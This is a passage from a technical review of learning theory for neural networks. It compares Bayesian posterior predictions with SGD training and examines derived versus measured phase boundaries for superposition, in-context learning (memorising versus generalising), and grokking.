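Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore do not treat training time as a stand-in for sample size. In their account, $\lambda$ helps determine which of two low-loss solutions has more posterior mass, and the optimiser determines whether and when the network moves from one to the other.

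The two variables are closer when every step uses new data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* sets $n$ equal to the batch size times the number of steps, which is the number of attempts at the task that have influenced the weights so far. The correspondence is still loose, because the posterior is a distribution over all of parameter space given all the data, whereas each SGD step makes a small change to the current weights.

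This is why barriers and starting points matter much more in training. The hexagon's posterior probability depends on the loss and volume around it, not on how hard it is to reach from the pentagon. An SGD run that starts with several outputs switched off may never come near the hexagon. In a long enough posterior sampling run, the starting point stops affecting the samples, but the stuck chains at 4,000 examples show that the required run can be too long to be practical.

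The noise in SGD also differs from that of the sampler used to estimate $\lambda$, which adds noise of equal size in every direction. SGD's noise comes from differences between batches. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), it depends on the current weights and is strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest. Experiments also suggest that it is often heavy-tailed, meaning that very large jumps are more common than in a normal distribution.

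According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), SGD approximates Bayesian inference if its noise is normally distributed, the same everywhere and equal in all directions, and if the minima are not degenerate. Neural networks violate these conditions. SGD can get stuck along a flat direction that a Bayesian learner would explore, and its weights can keep circling a critical point.

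The pentagon is a simple example. When a posterior sampler moves the bias of the ignored feature, only the prior constrains it. Since the prior is centred on zero, the sampler often brings the bias back to where the output can switch on again, whereas SGD leaves the bias where it is.

### How good a guide the posterior is

Lavie and colleagues derived the posterior boundary for the copying task described earlier and tested it with both a posterior sampler and the Adam optimiser. For softmax attention, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the sequence length times the square of its logarithm, so going from 25 to 50 items about triples it. The predicted boundary matched the drop in loss when they varied the amount of data together with either the sequence length or the number of distinct items.

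Training matches the posterior because, when the assumed noise is small, the posterior concentrates near its most probable weights, and training with a penalty on large weights favors the same ones. All the softmax runs reached the predicted best solution, even though the transition is first-order and they could have got stuck in the old minimum, which still exists after it.

Some runs with linear attention got stuck, and Lavie and colleagues left them out. That is reasonable for checking a derivation of the best solution, but it removes the evidence on how often training fails to find that solution. They also trained separate networks for each amount of data, so the agreement concerns where training ends and doesn't show that a single run passes through the same transitions in the same order.

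*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* follows individual training runs. An agent learned to reach a goal that was often in the top-left corner of a grid and otherwise could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the goal on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the goal. Each change brought a sharp drop in regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) and a rise in the estimated $\lambda$, as the Bayesian theory suggested. In the last stage, however, the estimate drifted downwards in every run while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The paper describes the exact relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

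Lee and colleagues also use Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training and test its predictions on real networks. One prediction is that the influence of one training example on another peaks, and may change sign, at a transition. They found both effects in a small linear network that learned to sort animals and plants into ever finer categories. An example of a dog first helped the network learn about sparrows and later hindered it. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern, so the effect does not depend on the Bayesian method of measuring influence.

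Defenders of this approach do not claim that SGD is equivalent to sampling from the posterior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) accepts that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights, but regards the theory as a useful guide to how structure develops. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, with reasonable training settings, the long-run distribution of the weights is locally a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. This adjustment is crucial for phase boundaries because a switch between phases depends on whether SGD can reach one from the other.

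*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little theoretical reason to expect SGD to prefer degenerate solutions, but notes growing evidence that SGD does. Its theory covers smooth losses, so ReLU networks would need a separate one.

On this evidence, the posterior is a good source of candidates for the solutions where training pauses. It can also predict where training ends, if training can reach the best solution. It is a poor predictor of when a network will switch solutions, and in the toy model it incorrectly predicts whether the network will switch at all.

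### A boundary that came from too little training

A mismatch between a derived boundary and a swept map can also have a more mundane cause. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the sweep of the original toy model with 20 hidden dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. Each network trained for 1,500 steps, with three random seeds per setting.

With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension and the loss can be zero, so there is no reason for superposition at any sparsity. In the sweep, however, about 8% of features appeared to share dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. When Bal trained these networks for 8,000 steps instead, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

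At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature is active in only one input in a hundred, so few training inputs carry any information about it. The starting weights are 20 random directions in 20 dimensions, which overlap so much that each has a capacity of about one half, the same as a feature in an antipodal pair. A network that has barely begun to train can therefore look as if it has learned superposition.

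The error was easy to miss because it resembled the expected result, with superposition appearing as features became sparser. More random seeds would not have exposed it, since every network would have been trained for the same short time. Bal noticed it only because the sweep included a case with a known answer.

Bal also avoided mislabelling all the features as dropped when their capacity was low. With 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, the network represented every feature, with each one overlapping slightly with many others. Each feature had a capacity of only about 0.08, but their directions had an average squared length of about 1.4, and the loss was low.

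### Telling a wrong derivation from incomplete training

When a derived boundary and a trained one disagree, a few checks can usually narrow down the cause:

1. Train the networks near the boundary several times longer, especially where features are sparse. If the boundary moves, the original training was too short.
2. Include a setting with a known answer, such as one with as many dimensions as features. If the sweep gets this wrong, fix the training or the labels before questioning the theory.
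3. For a boundary derived from losses alone, compare the trained networks' loss on fresh data with the predicted winner's. A lower loss points to a missing or badly tuned candidate, and a higher one to incomplete training.
4. Start some networks at the predicted winner with a little noise added. If they stay there and have a lower loss than the others, the prediction may be right even though ordinary training doesn't find that solution. If they move to a different solution with a lower loss, the prediction is wrong.
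5. For a boundary that depends on $n$, sample the posterior with chains that start in each competing phase. If the chains agree with one another but not with the formula, look for an error in $\lambda$ or the constants. If they disagree with one another, the sampler hasn't converged and the test is inconclusive.

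## Memorising and generalising in in-context learning

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and study it by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks. Some of these transformers learn to recognise only the tasks in their training data, while others learn a method that also works on new tasks. Unlike the training runs in the toy model of superposition, most of these experiments use new sequences at every training step, so more steps also mean more data.

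### The two predictors

Before training, the experimenter draws a fixed set of $D$ tasks from a broad distribution. Every training sequence comes from one of these tasks, chosen at random. The memorising predictor gives zero probability to any other task. It averages the predictions of the $D$ tasks, weighting each by the task's probability given the sequence so far. The generalising predictor does the same calculation over every task that the broad distribution could have produced.

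For example, suppose each task is an urn of red and blue balls, and each sequence is a series of draws with replacement. There are two training urns, one 90% red and the other 20% red. If the first three draws are red, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn, and so gives red a probability of 89% on the next draw. The generalising predictor starts with equal probability on all proportions, which amounts to adding one to the count of each colour, and gives red a probability of 80%. If the balls come from a new urn that is half red, the generalising predictor approaches 50% as draws accumulate, while the memorising predictor settles on 20% because the second urn is the closer match.

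On the training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected loss because its assumption is true there. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate its advantage over the generalising predictor when there are $m$ types of ball. After a large number of draws $t$, the generalising predictor's loss is still about $(m-1)/2t$ above that of someone who knows the urn, since it has to estimate $m-1$ proportions. The memorising predictor only has to identify one of $D$ known urns, so its excess loss falls exponentially once $t$ is well above $\log D$.

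A larger $D$ shrinks this advantage, because the known urns become harder to tell apart and come closer to covering every possibility. It also makes memorising more complex. Storing 4,096 urns with eight types of ball takes 28,672 numbers, while the counting rule is the same for any $D$.

### The swept map

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared transformers with these predictors in three settings:

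| Setting | One task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The proportions in one urn | Averages over the training urns | Adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | Hidden coefficients that turn inputs into noisy outputs | Averages over the training coefficients | Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) |
| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Uses the labels of similar training items | Uses the labels of similar items in the input |

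For each map, they trained 11 transformers, with $D$ ranging from 4 to 4,096, for 100,000 steps. They compared each network's predictions $h$ with the generalising predictor $G$ and the memorising predictor $M$ at many points during training, and coloured the map by

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance between predictions. The value is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor.

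The axes are $D$ and the number of training steps $N$. With few tasks, the networks memorise early, and with many tasks they still generalise at the end of training. With an intermediate number, they first generalise and later memorise, a pattern known as transient generalisation. The same layout appeared in all three settings. Wurgaft and colleagues made 72 maps, varying the sequence length, task dimension and layer width.

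### The log-odds boundary

To derive the boundary, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the predictors as two hypotheses and training as the accumulation of evidence between them. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers, not names of phases. $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss on training tasks minus the memorising predictor's.

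An ideal Bayesian learner would gain evidence in proportion to $N$. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network uses its data less efficiently, and they base the rate on the common observation that the loss approaches its final value as $A/N^\alpha$. Summing this remaining loss over $N$ steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which they use as the effective number of examples. If $\alpha$ were $1/2$, four times as many steps would provide twice the evidence. The factor $\gamma$ sets the overall rate.

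The second term is the difference in complexity:

$$\Delta K^\beta=\log 2\,\big(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta\big)$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code, together with any stored table of tasks, with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest size in bits. The exponent $\beta$ converts program length into a penalty for the transformer.

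Unlike the term $\Delta\lambda\log n$ in the free energy, this penalty does not change during training, so it acts like the constant $\Delta c$.

The boundary is where $\eta=0$. Solving for the number of steps gives

$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

As $D$ grows, the numerator rises and $\Delta L$ falls, both of which delay the switch to memorising. For large $D$ the stored table makes up most of the program, so $K_M$ is roughly proportional to $D$. With $\alpha=\beta=1/2$, $N^*$ would be proportional to $D$ if $\Delta L$ were constant, but it grows faster because $\Delta L$ shrinks. The formula doesn't guarantee superlinear growth for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the prediction depends partly on their fitted values.

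The theory also predicts that, near the boundary, the network's prediction is a blend of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising predictor. The boundary is therefore a narrow band in which this weight changes quickly.

### Tests of the boundary

For each map, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to the transformers' predictions in 80% of the cells and held out the other 20%. The blend matched the transformers closely in both groups. Averaged over the maps, $R^2$ was 0.97 for linear regression, the rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns, and the agreement was 0.92 for classification. Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the derived probability of memorising to $d_{\text{rel}}$, but the two correlated at 0.98 or above in every setting.

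Held-out cells from the same grid are a fairly easy test, because neighbouring cells often behave alike. The prediction about $N^*$ is a harder test. Wurgaft and colleagues measured when $d_{\text{rel}}$ crossed 0.5 in the urn setting, training for 2 million steps at $D=256$ and 10 million at $D=512$. The time did grow faster than $D$, and most of the switches happened close to the predicted times, but the last two came later.

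This experiment also needed a learning rate that decreased during training. At a constant learning rate, some networks levelled off before fully adopting the memorising predictor, which is inconsistent with the formula. In linear regression, decreasing the learning rate fixed this when the rate had first risen to its peak over 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000.

### How much of the boundary is derived

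The theory gives the form of the boundary, but its position depends largely on the fit. In Wurgaft and colleagues' ablations, removing $\beta$ makes the penalty for complexity much too steep, and removing $\alpha$ makes memorisation happen much too fast. An ideal Bayesian learner that uses compressed program length as its prior would therefore not reproduce the map.

The fit also uses a single value of $\gamma$ for the whole map, although in the derivation $\gamma$ depends on a predictor's loss, which varies with $D$. In three of the classification maps, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by 5, because they could not explain with the compressed sizes why networks memorised when there were few items. They also excluded the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network, using a cutoff they chose by inspection.

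The choice of candidate predictors is easier to defend. Each is the best possible predictor for a distribution that the experimenter specified in advance, so nobody had to invent it to match the networks, although Wurgaft and colleagues did know from earlier experiments to look for both kinds of behaviour. They also point out that an earlier method fitted a separate blend in every cell, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of these maps and could not predict a new cell, whereas their formula uses three numbers. That is strong evidence for a simple relationship between $N$, $D$ and the blend, but weaker evidence for the explanation of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For instance, $\beta$ falls as the layers get wider, which Wurgaft and colleagues interpret as a weaker preference for simplicity in larger networks.

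### A theory without fitted parameters

Cagnetta and Christensen call this framework phenomenological, and derive the scales for the urn setting from the data alone. Let $n$ be the number of training sequences and $T$ their length. An ideal learner has to estimate $D(m-1)$ proportions, which leaves it with an average excess loss of about

$$\frac{D(m-1)}{2nT}$$

above the memorising predictor. This is the $\lambda/n$ rule for prediction error, with $\lambda$ equal to half the number of unknown proportions and $nT$ draws as the data. Memorising therefore becomes possible when the number of draws, $nT$, exceeds the number of parameters, roughly $Dm$.

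The generalising predictor is a much simpler function of the counts. Up to normalisation it is linear, so a learner can find it by estimating about $m^2$ parameters, however many urns there are. The estimation error, $m^2/2nT$, has to be smaller than $g$, the average loss that counting saves compared with treating all ball types as equally likely. This gives

$$n_{\text{gen}}\approx\frac{m^2}{2Tg},\qquad n_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{Dm}{T}$$

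With 32 types of ball, 512 urns and sequences of 128 draws, $g$ is about 0.23, so the scales are about 17 and 128 sequences. Generalising comes first if $D$ is well above $m/2g$, which is about 70 here. The two scales are where each solution starts to emerge, not exact crossing points.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on data sets of many sizes. When they divided the amount of data by the predicted scale, the learning curves for different $m$ and $D$ lined up, and the networks' excess loss fell at the predicted rate. The argument still lacks a proof that a transformer learns the counting rule as if it were estimating a linear map. They also object to the word "memorising", because the predictor stores the urns rather than the individual training sequences, so it still predicts new sequences from those urns well.

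Their formula makes the delays in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments look surprisingly long. With 256 urns, eight types of ball and sequences of 128 draws, an ideal learner's excess loss after 2,560 sequences would be about 0.003 per draw, roughly a tenth of what knowing the urns saves. Those sequences make up only 40 training steps of 64 sequences each, yet Wurgaft and colleagues allowed 2 million steps to see the switch at this $D$. Most of the delay therefore comes from how slowly gradient training learns the urns, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have to account for it. Cagnetta and Christensen avoid the problem by searching for good training settings and measuring the amount of data instead of the number of steps. They leave the course of training to future work.

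### Transient ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues studied the linear regression setting with a complexity measure of the network itself. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on 1 to 32,768 tasks, and also on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each sequence had 16 input-output pairs, and each task had eight coefficients.

Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended in between. For 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, so the generalising solution was transient.

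Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs throughout training, using principal component analysis to reduce them to two dimensions. With few tasks, networks headed straight for the memorising predictor. With more tasks, their paths bent further towards ridge regression on the way. The analysis used no information about either predictor, though the two dimensions captured only 27.5% of the variation.

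The free energy gives a qualitative explanation. With few tasks, the memorising solution should have a lower loss and a lower $\lambda$ than ridge regression, so ridge regression has no advantage. With an intermediate number of tasks, memorising should have a lower loss but a higher $\lambda$, so the free energy favours ridge regression first and memorising later. With many tasks, the loss gap is small and the difference in $\lambda$ is large, so the switch to memorising should come very late.

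To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by sampling around the final weights. They could not measure it for the ideal predictors, because $\lambda$ is a property of a particular set of weights. The estimates for memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began, as the explanation requires. But the estimates levelled off above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly implement the memorising predictor. If the plateau is real, only the shrinking loss gap can explain why the switch keeps getting later.

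They did not calculate a boundary from these estimates, and the free energy doesn't match the results for large $D$. It implies that memorising is always favoured eventually, but above the threshold the networks continued to approximate ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons. Wurgaft and colleagues argue for insufficient training, because in their regression runs $d_{\text{rel}}$ was still rising at $D=512$ after 100,000 steps. But those networks were still approaching both predictors, and the memorising one faster, so the rise doesn't prove that they would eventually switch to memorising.

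### Learning speed instead of preference

A competing account derives the boundary by comparing how long each solution takes to learn, instead of comparing their scores on loss and complexity. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a classification task in which the correct label always appears somewhere in the input. In their one-layer transformer, the attention mechanism can learn to copy that label, while the feedforward layers can learn the labels of all $D$ training items. The two parts learn almost independently, except that whichever is ahead reduces the error that the other learns from. If the feedforward layers memorise all the labels first, copying never develops.

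The time needed to learn copying is proportional to the length of the input and doesn't depend on $D$. In separate experiments, Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed to memorise grows as $D^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal puts the threshold at

$$D^*\propto(\text{input length})^{1/0.7}$$

an exponent of about 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. Limited capacity can't explain this threshold, because the feedforward layers were able to memorise all the items on both sides of it.

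Two other results are hard to explain by a posterior preference. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on one of the starting weights, whereas a posterior does not depend on the starting weights. When Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold from different starting weights, each learned copying fairly early or not at all, but the log-odds formula predicts that every network there would blend the two solutions. In Nguyen and Reddy's account, generalisation is transient only if a penalty on large weights acts more strongly on attention. Memorisation then continues slowly until copying no longer lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty.

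*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also derives behaviour over the course of training. In its main example, the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, directly tested the role of learning speed. They trained networks to predict sequences from $D$ Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the previous state. When $D$ was below about 94, the networks memorised the chains without first learning the full generalising solution, which estimates these probabilities from the input. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of that solution by rescaling some of its gradients, the threshold roughly doubled. The rescaling changed neither the network nor the loss, so it could not have changed the posterior.

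In a second experiment, they sped up memorisation by telling the feedforward layer which chain had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This result is less decisive because the extra information also makes the memorising solution simpler, so a theory based on complexity would predict a rise too.

Reddy is also an author of the paper by Wurgaft and colleagues, which presents the two approaches as complementary. On that view, the trade-off between loss and complexity happens through competition between parts of the network. The rescaling experiment limits this reconciliation. The log-odds formula could fit the shifted threshold with a different $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, but one could not predict the new values from the losses or program lengths.

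Gibson and colleagues find evidence of a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, above which generalisation would be permanent. Below it, the time between learning to generalise and starting to memorise grows with the number of chains $D$ roughly as $1/(7{,}000-D)^2$, so it quadruples between 5,000 and 6,000 chains. The log-odds formula has no such threshold, because $N^*$ is finite whenever memorising has the lower loss. The evidence for the threshold is extrapolated, since no training run can show that a network would never switch. A second estimate, based on the fraction of chains that networks memorise, is nearer 5,000.

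They attribute this threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into a prediction lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorise more, which is consistent with both this explanation and their own.

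## Memorising and generalising in grokking

A network groks when it fits its training examples early and learns to handle new ones only much later. Researchers first reported this in 2021. The standard test case is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. (Here $p$ is a prime, not a density.) With $p=113$ there are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on some of them. It can memorise the answers to those pairs, or it can learn a trigonometric method that works for every pair.

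In the in-context learning experiments, the memorising predictor had the lower loss on the training tasks. In grokking, both solutions reach almost zero training loss, so the difference in their complexity must determine the boundary.

### The critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use weight norm as the measure of complexity. Their networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so they minimise

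$$L_{\text{train}}+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that gives each possible answer a score. Even when every training answer is right, raising the score of the correct answer still lowers the loss a little, but it takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it reaches a given score with a small norm.

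A memorising circuit has to store each additional training example, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset. A generalising circuit already gets the new examples right, so its norm stays the same. Memorising should therefore need a smaller norm than generalising on small datasets and a larger one on large datasets. The two norms are equal at the critical dataset size.

This size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay. When the two circuits produce equal scores, they have the same training loss, so the one that reaches those scores with a smaller norm has the lower total loss at any positive $\rho$.

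A network can also run both circuits at once and add their scores. Suppose that multiplying all the weights in a circuit by $c$ multiplies its scores by $c^\kappa$. In a ReLU network without biases, $\kappa$ is the number of layers. If the generalising circuit contributes a score of $g$ and the memorising circuit a score of $m$, and their squared norms add up, the total is

$$g^{2/\kappa}P_{\text{gen}}^2+m^{2/\kappa}P_{\text{mem}}^2$$

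where $P_{\text{gen}}$ and $P_{\text{mem}}$ are the norms needed for a score of 1. Hold $g+m$ fixed. For $\kappa<2$ the minimum is a mixture whose proportions change smoothly as $P_{\text{mem}}$ grows. For $\kappa>2$ the minimum uses only the cheaper circuit, so the best network switches completely when the two norms are equal. The same competition can therefore give a continuous or a first-order transition.

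### Ungrokking and other tests

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers, mostly with $p=113$. They isolated memorising by training networks on random labels, which follow no rule, and isolated generalising by using large datasets and checking that the trigonometric method produced over 95% of the output. For a given score, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. However, results varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less norm than some generalising ones.

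Varma and colleagues also tested for "ungrokking". They trained a network on all the pairs until it was perfect, then continued training on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero. The network had seen no new examples and its training loss was already tiny, so it probably lost the rule because memorising a small subset takes a smaller parameter norm than the rule does. As predicted, the drop was sharp and came at almost the same subset size for a range of weight decay strengths.

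They also looked for mixtures near the critical size by training 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. The theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them.

The theory also has no formula for how fast the memorising solution's norm grows, so the critical size has to be found by experiment. And it relies on weight decay, although networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar regularising effect.

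### A case with an explicit formula

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses a simpler model in which the memorising norm can be calculated. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One input feature equals the label times a small strength $s$, and $d$ further features are pure noise. The network multiplies the useful feature by the product of two weights and each noise feature by a weight of its own. If there are more noise features than training examples, the network can fit every training label through chance correlations.

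Using only the useful feature takes a squared norm of $2/s$. Fitting $n$ labels from noise alone takes, on average,

$$M=\frac{n}{d-n-1}$$

which grows rapidly as $n$ approaches $d$. Let $\theta$ be the share of the correct output that comes from the useful feature. With very weak weight decay, the best network fits the training labels exactly and minimises

$$\frac{2\theta}{s}+(1-\theta)^2M,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta=1-\frac{1}{sM}$$

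or $\theta=0$ when this is negative. With 400 noise features and $s=0.1$, the best network ignores the useful feature up to about 363 examples. The share then rises to 0.5 at 380 examples and 0.77 at 390. The strength of weight decay has dropped out, as Varma and colleagues argue it should, and the transition is continuous. Comparing only the two pure solutions would put the boundary at 380 examples, where each has a squared norm of 20, but an even mixture needs only 15.

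Stronger weight decay moves the boundary, because the best network then has smaller weights and a higher training loss. When the number of examples $n$ exceeds the number of noise features $d$, the best network drops the useful feature once the weight decay $\rho$ exceeds about $s(1-d/n)$. For 400 examples, 360 noise features and $s=0.01$, this threshold is 0.001, and the network did not grok in Gning and Dohmatob's experiment with that much weight decay.

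Near the boundary, training settings can also determine the outcome. Tian (2025) argues in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* that memorising and generalising optima can coexist there. With $p=127$, networks trained on 20% of the pairs generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but not at 0.005.

### A free energy for single neurons

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) calculates the posterior instead of comparing norms. In its main example, the target depends on one hidden direction in the input and has a linear part and a cubic part, the latter with coefficient $-0.3$. When the network is very wide, its hidden neurons depend on one another only through the whole network's remaining error.

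The quantity to minimise is the negative log posterior probability of a single neuron, written as a function of its overlap $a$ with the hidden direction. With the prior used in their experiments, it is

$$\frac{S(a)}{d}=a^2-\frac{u}{\pi}\,\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}\left(b-c\,\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, and $b$ and $c$ are the linear and cubic parts of the target that the network has yet to learn. The term $a^2$ is the cost under the prior, and the other term is the neuron's gain from reducing the remaining error. With the architecture and prior fixed, $u$ is proportional to $(n/\sigma^2)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so doubling the number of examples has the same effect as halving the noise variance.

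When $u$ is small, the lowest minimum is at $a=0$, and all the neurons fluctuate around it. At $u\approx30.2$, two minima away from zero become as low as the one at zero. If all the neurons moved there at once, the error would shrink, and so would the benefit of moving. Only some of them move, much as only some of a compressed vapour condenses into droplets, and the minima stay equally low over a range of $u$. Rubin and colleagues call this the mixed phase and identify it with grokking. At still higher $u$, the minimum at zero is higher than the other two, and all the neurons align with the hidden direction. The boundary therefore covers a range of $u$, even in an infinitely large system.

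Solving for the remaining error at $u=30.2$ gives $b\approx0.295$, with $c$ still at $-0.3$. For $a^2=0.5$, the prior term is 0.5 and the gain is $9.61\times\tfrac13\times(0.295+0.1)^2\approx0.50$, so $S$ is the same as at zero. This puts the new minima at overlaps of about $\pm0.7$, closer to zero than the roughly $\pm1$ that Rubin and colleagues give. The barrier between the minima is only about 0.01 in $S/d$. With 150 inputs, a neuron at the top of the barrier is about 4.5 times less probable than one at a minimum, so the transition should look blurred in a network of this size.

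Rubin and colleagues checked the prediction on 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. They added noise to the training steps and trained for long enough to sample the posterior. For these settings, $u$ reaches 30.2 at a noise variance of 0.18. As they lowered the noise variance, the networks began to learn the cubic part near 0.18, and the change was sharper in larger networks. The distribution of overlaps was also closer to the predicted one in larger networks, with the largest discrepancies near the transition. By comparison, the standard theory of infinitely wide networks, in which neurons don't align in this way, implies that learning the cubic part takes about 500,000 examples.

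The results for modular addition come from solving the equations numerically for $p=401$. No new networks were trained to test them, and the evidence cited is agreement with earlier experiments. The mixed phase runs from a noise variance of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% across it. Using all the input pairs and adding an unusual penalty on large weights keeps the calculation tractable.

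The larger limitation is that the calculation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test error, which they do observe in experiments with finite data. The theory explains why neurons suddenly align with a useful direction, but the network it describes before that change has not memorised the training set.

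### Ranking the solutions by λ

Cullen and colleagues compare the solutions through $\lambda$, for a network with $2p$ inputs, $K$ hidden units that square their inputs, and $p$ outputs. Each hidden unit has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. One direction is free, because multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $c^2$ leaves the output unchanged. For a generalising solution that uses all its units, this gives

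$$\lambda_{\text{gen}}=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

For the memorising solution, they assume that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights adapt. When $K$ is larger than $2p-1$ but much smaller than $p^2$, the result is

$$\frac{p(2p-1)}{2}\le\lambda_{\text{mem}}\le\frac{pK}{2}$$

Cullen and colleagues use these formulas to argue that the generalising solution has the lower $\lambda$ and therefore the larger share of the posterior. But for their main experiment, with $p=53$ and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a $\lambda_{\text{gen}}$ of 80,896 and a $\lambda_{\text{mem}}$ of at most 27,136, which is the opposite order. They note that $\lambda$ falls in proportion to the number of effective units, but the generalising solution would have to use fewer than about a third of the units to have the lower $\lambda$. The comparison is also uneven, because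 the memorising formula leaves out the hidden weights, which could also vary under the posterior.

The measurements are stronger evidence for their ranking than the formulas are. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated $\lambda$ peaked while test accuracy was still low and fell as accuracy rose. Changing the sampler's settings moved the estimates by orders of magnitude, so only the trend is informative. The final estimates grew in proportion to $K$, although networks of every width generalised, which suggests that wider networks do not simply leave the extra units unused.

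None of the formulas contains the number of training examples, so they can't predict a critical dataset size. Cullen and colleagues also don't claim to predict when the switch happens, which they leave to optimisation.

### Does grokking sharpen with size?

In physics, a phase transition has to become sharper as the system grows, so a steep accuracy curve at one size doesn't establish one. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether grokking does this by using the prime $p$ as the system size and keeping the transformer and its training settings fixed. The control parameter is the fraction of pairs used for training.

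They detected the generalising solution without relying on accuracy, by measuring how strongly the network's internal activations concentrated in five leading directions. They trained 50 networks at each of ten fractions for 13 primes between 53 and 251, then ran a finer sweep with primes up to 397.

The change did become steeper with $p$. Bi and colleagues also computed a statistic of the variation between runs. Its curves for different sizes should cross at the boundary, and they crossed near a fraction of 0.39 in the broad sweep and 0.42 in the finer one. The peak in the variation between runs kept growing with $p$. A model in which the peak grows without limit fitted better than one in which it levels off, as it would in a smooth crossover. The difference on the Akaike information criterion was 11.4 and then 16.8 points, and 10 is already strong evidence. However, Bi and colleagues tested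 only one simple form of levelling off.

The order of the transition remains open. At the largest sizes, the crossing statistic turned negative, which hints at a first-order transition. But if two separate minima coexist, the runs should have split into two groups, and they didn't.

It is also unclear whether this boundary marks a change in which solution is favoured. Each run stopped after at most 40,000 steps. Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise with 12% to 16% of the pairs, far below 39%, but some took millions of passes. Their architecture was different, so the fractions aren't directly comparable. Still, some networks below Bi and colleagues' boundary may have needed more steps. Repeating the sweep with much longer runs would show whether the crossing moves.

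### Grokking as slow relaxation

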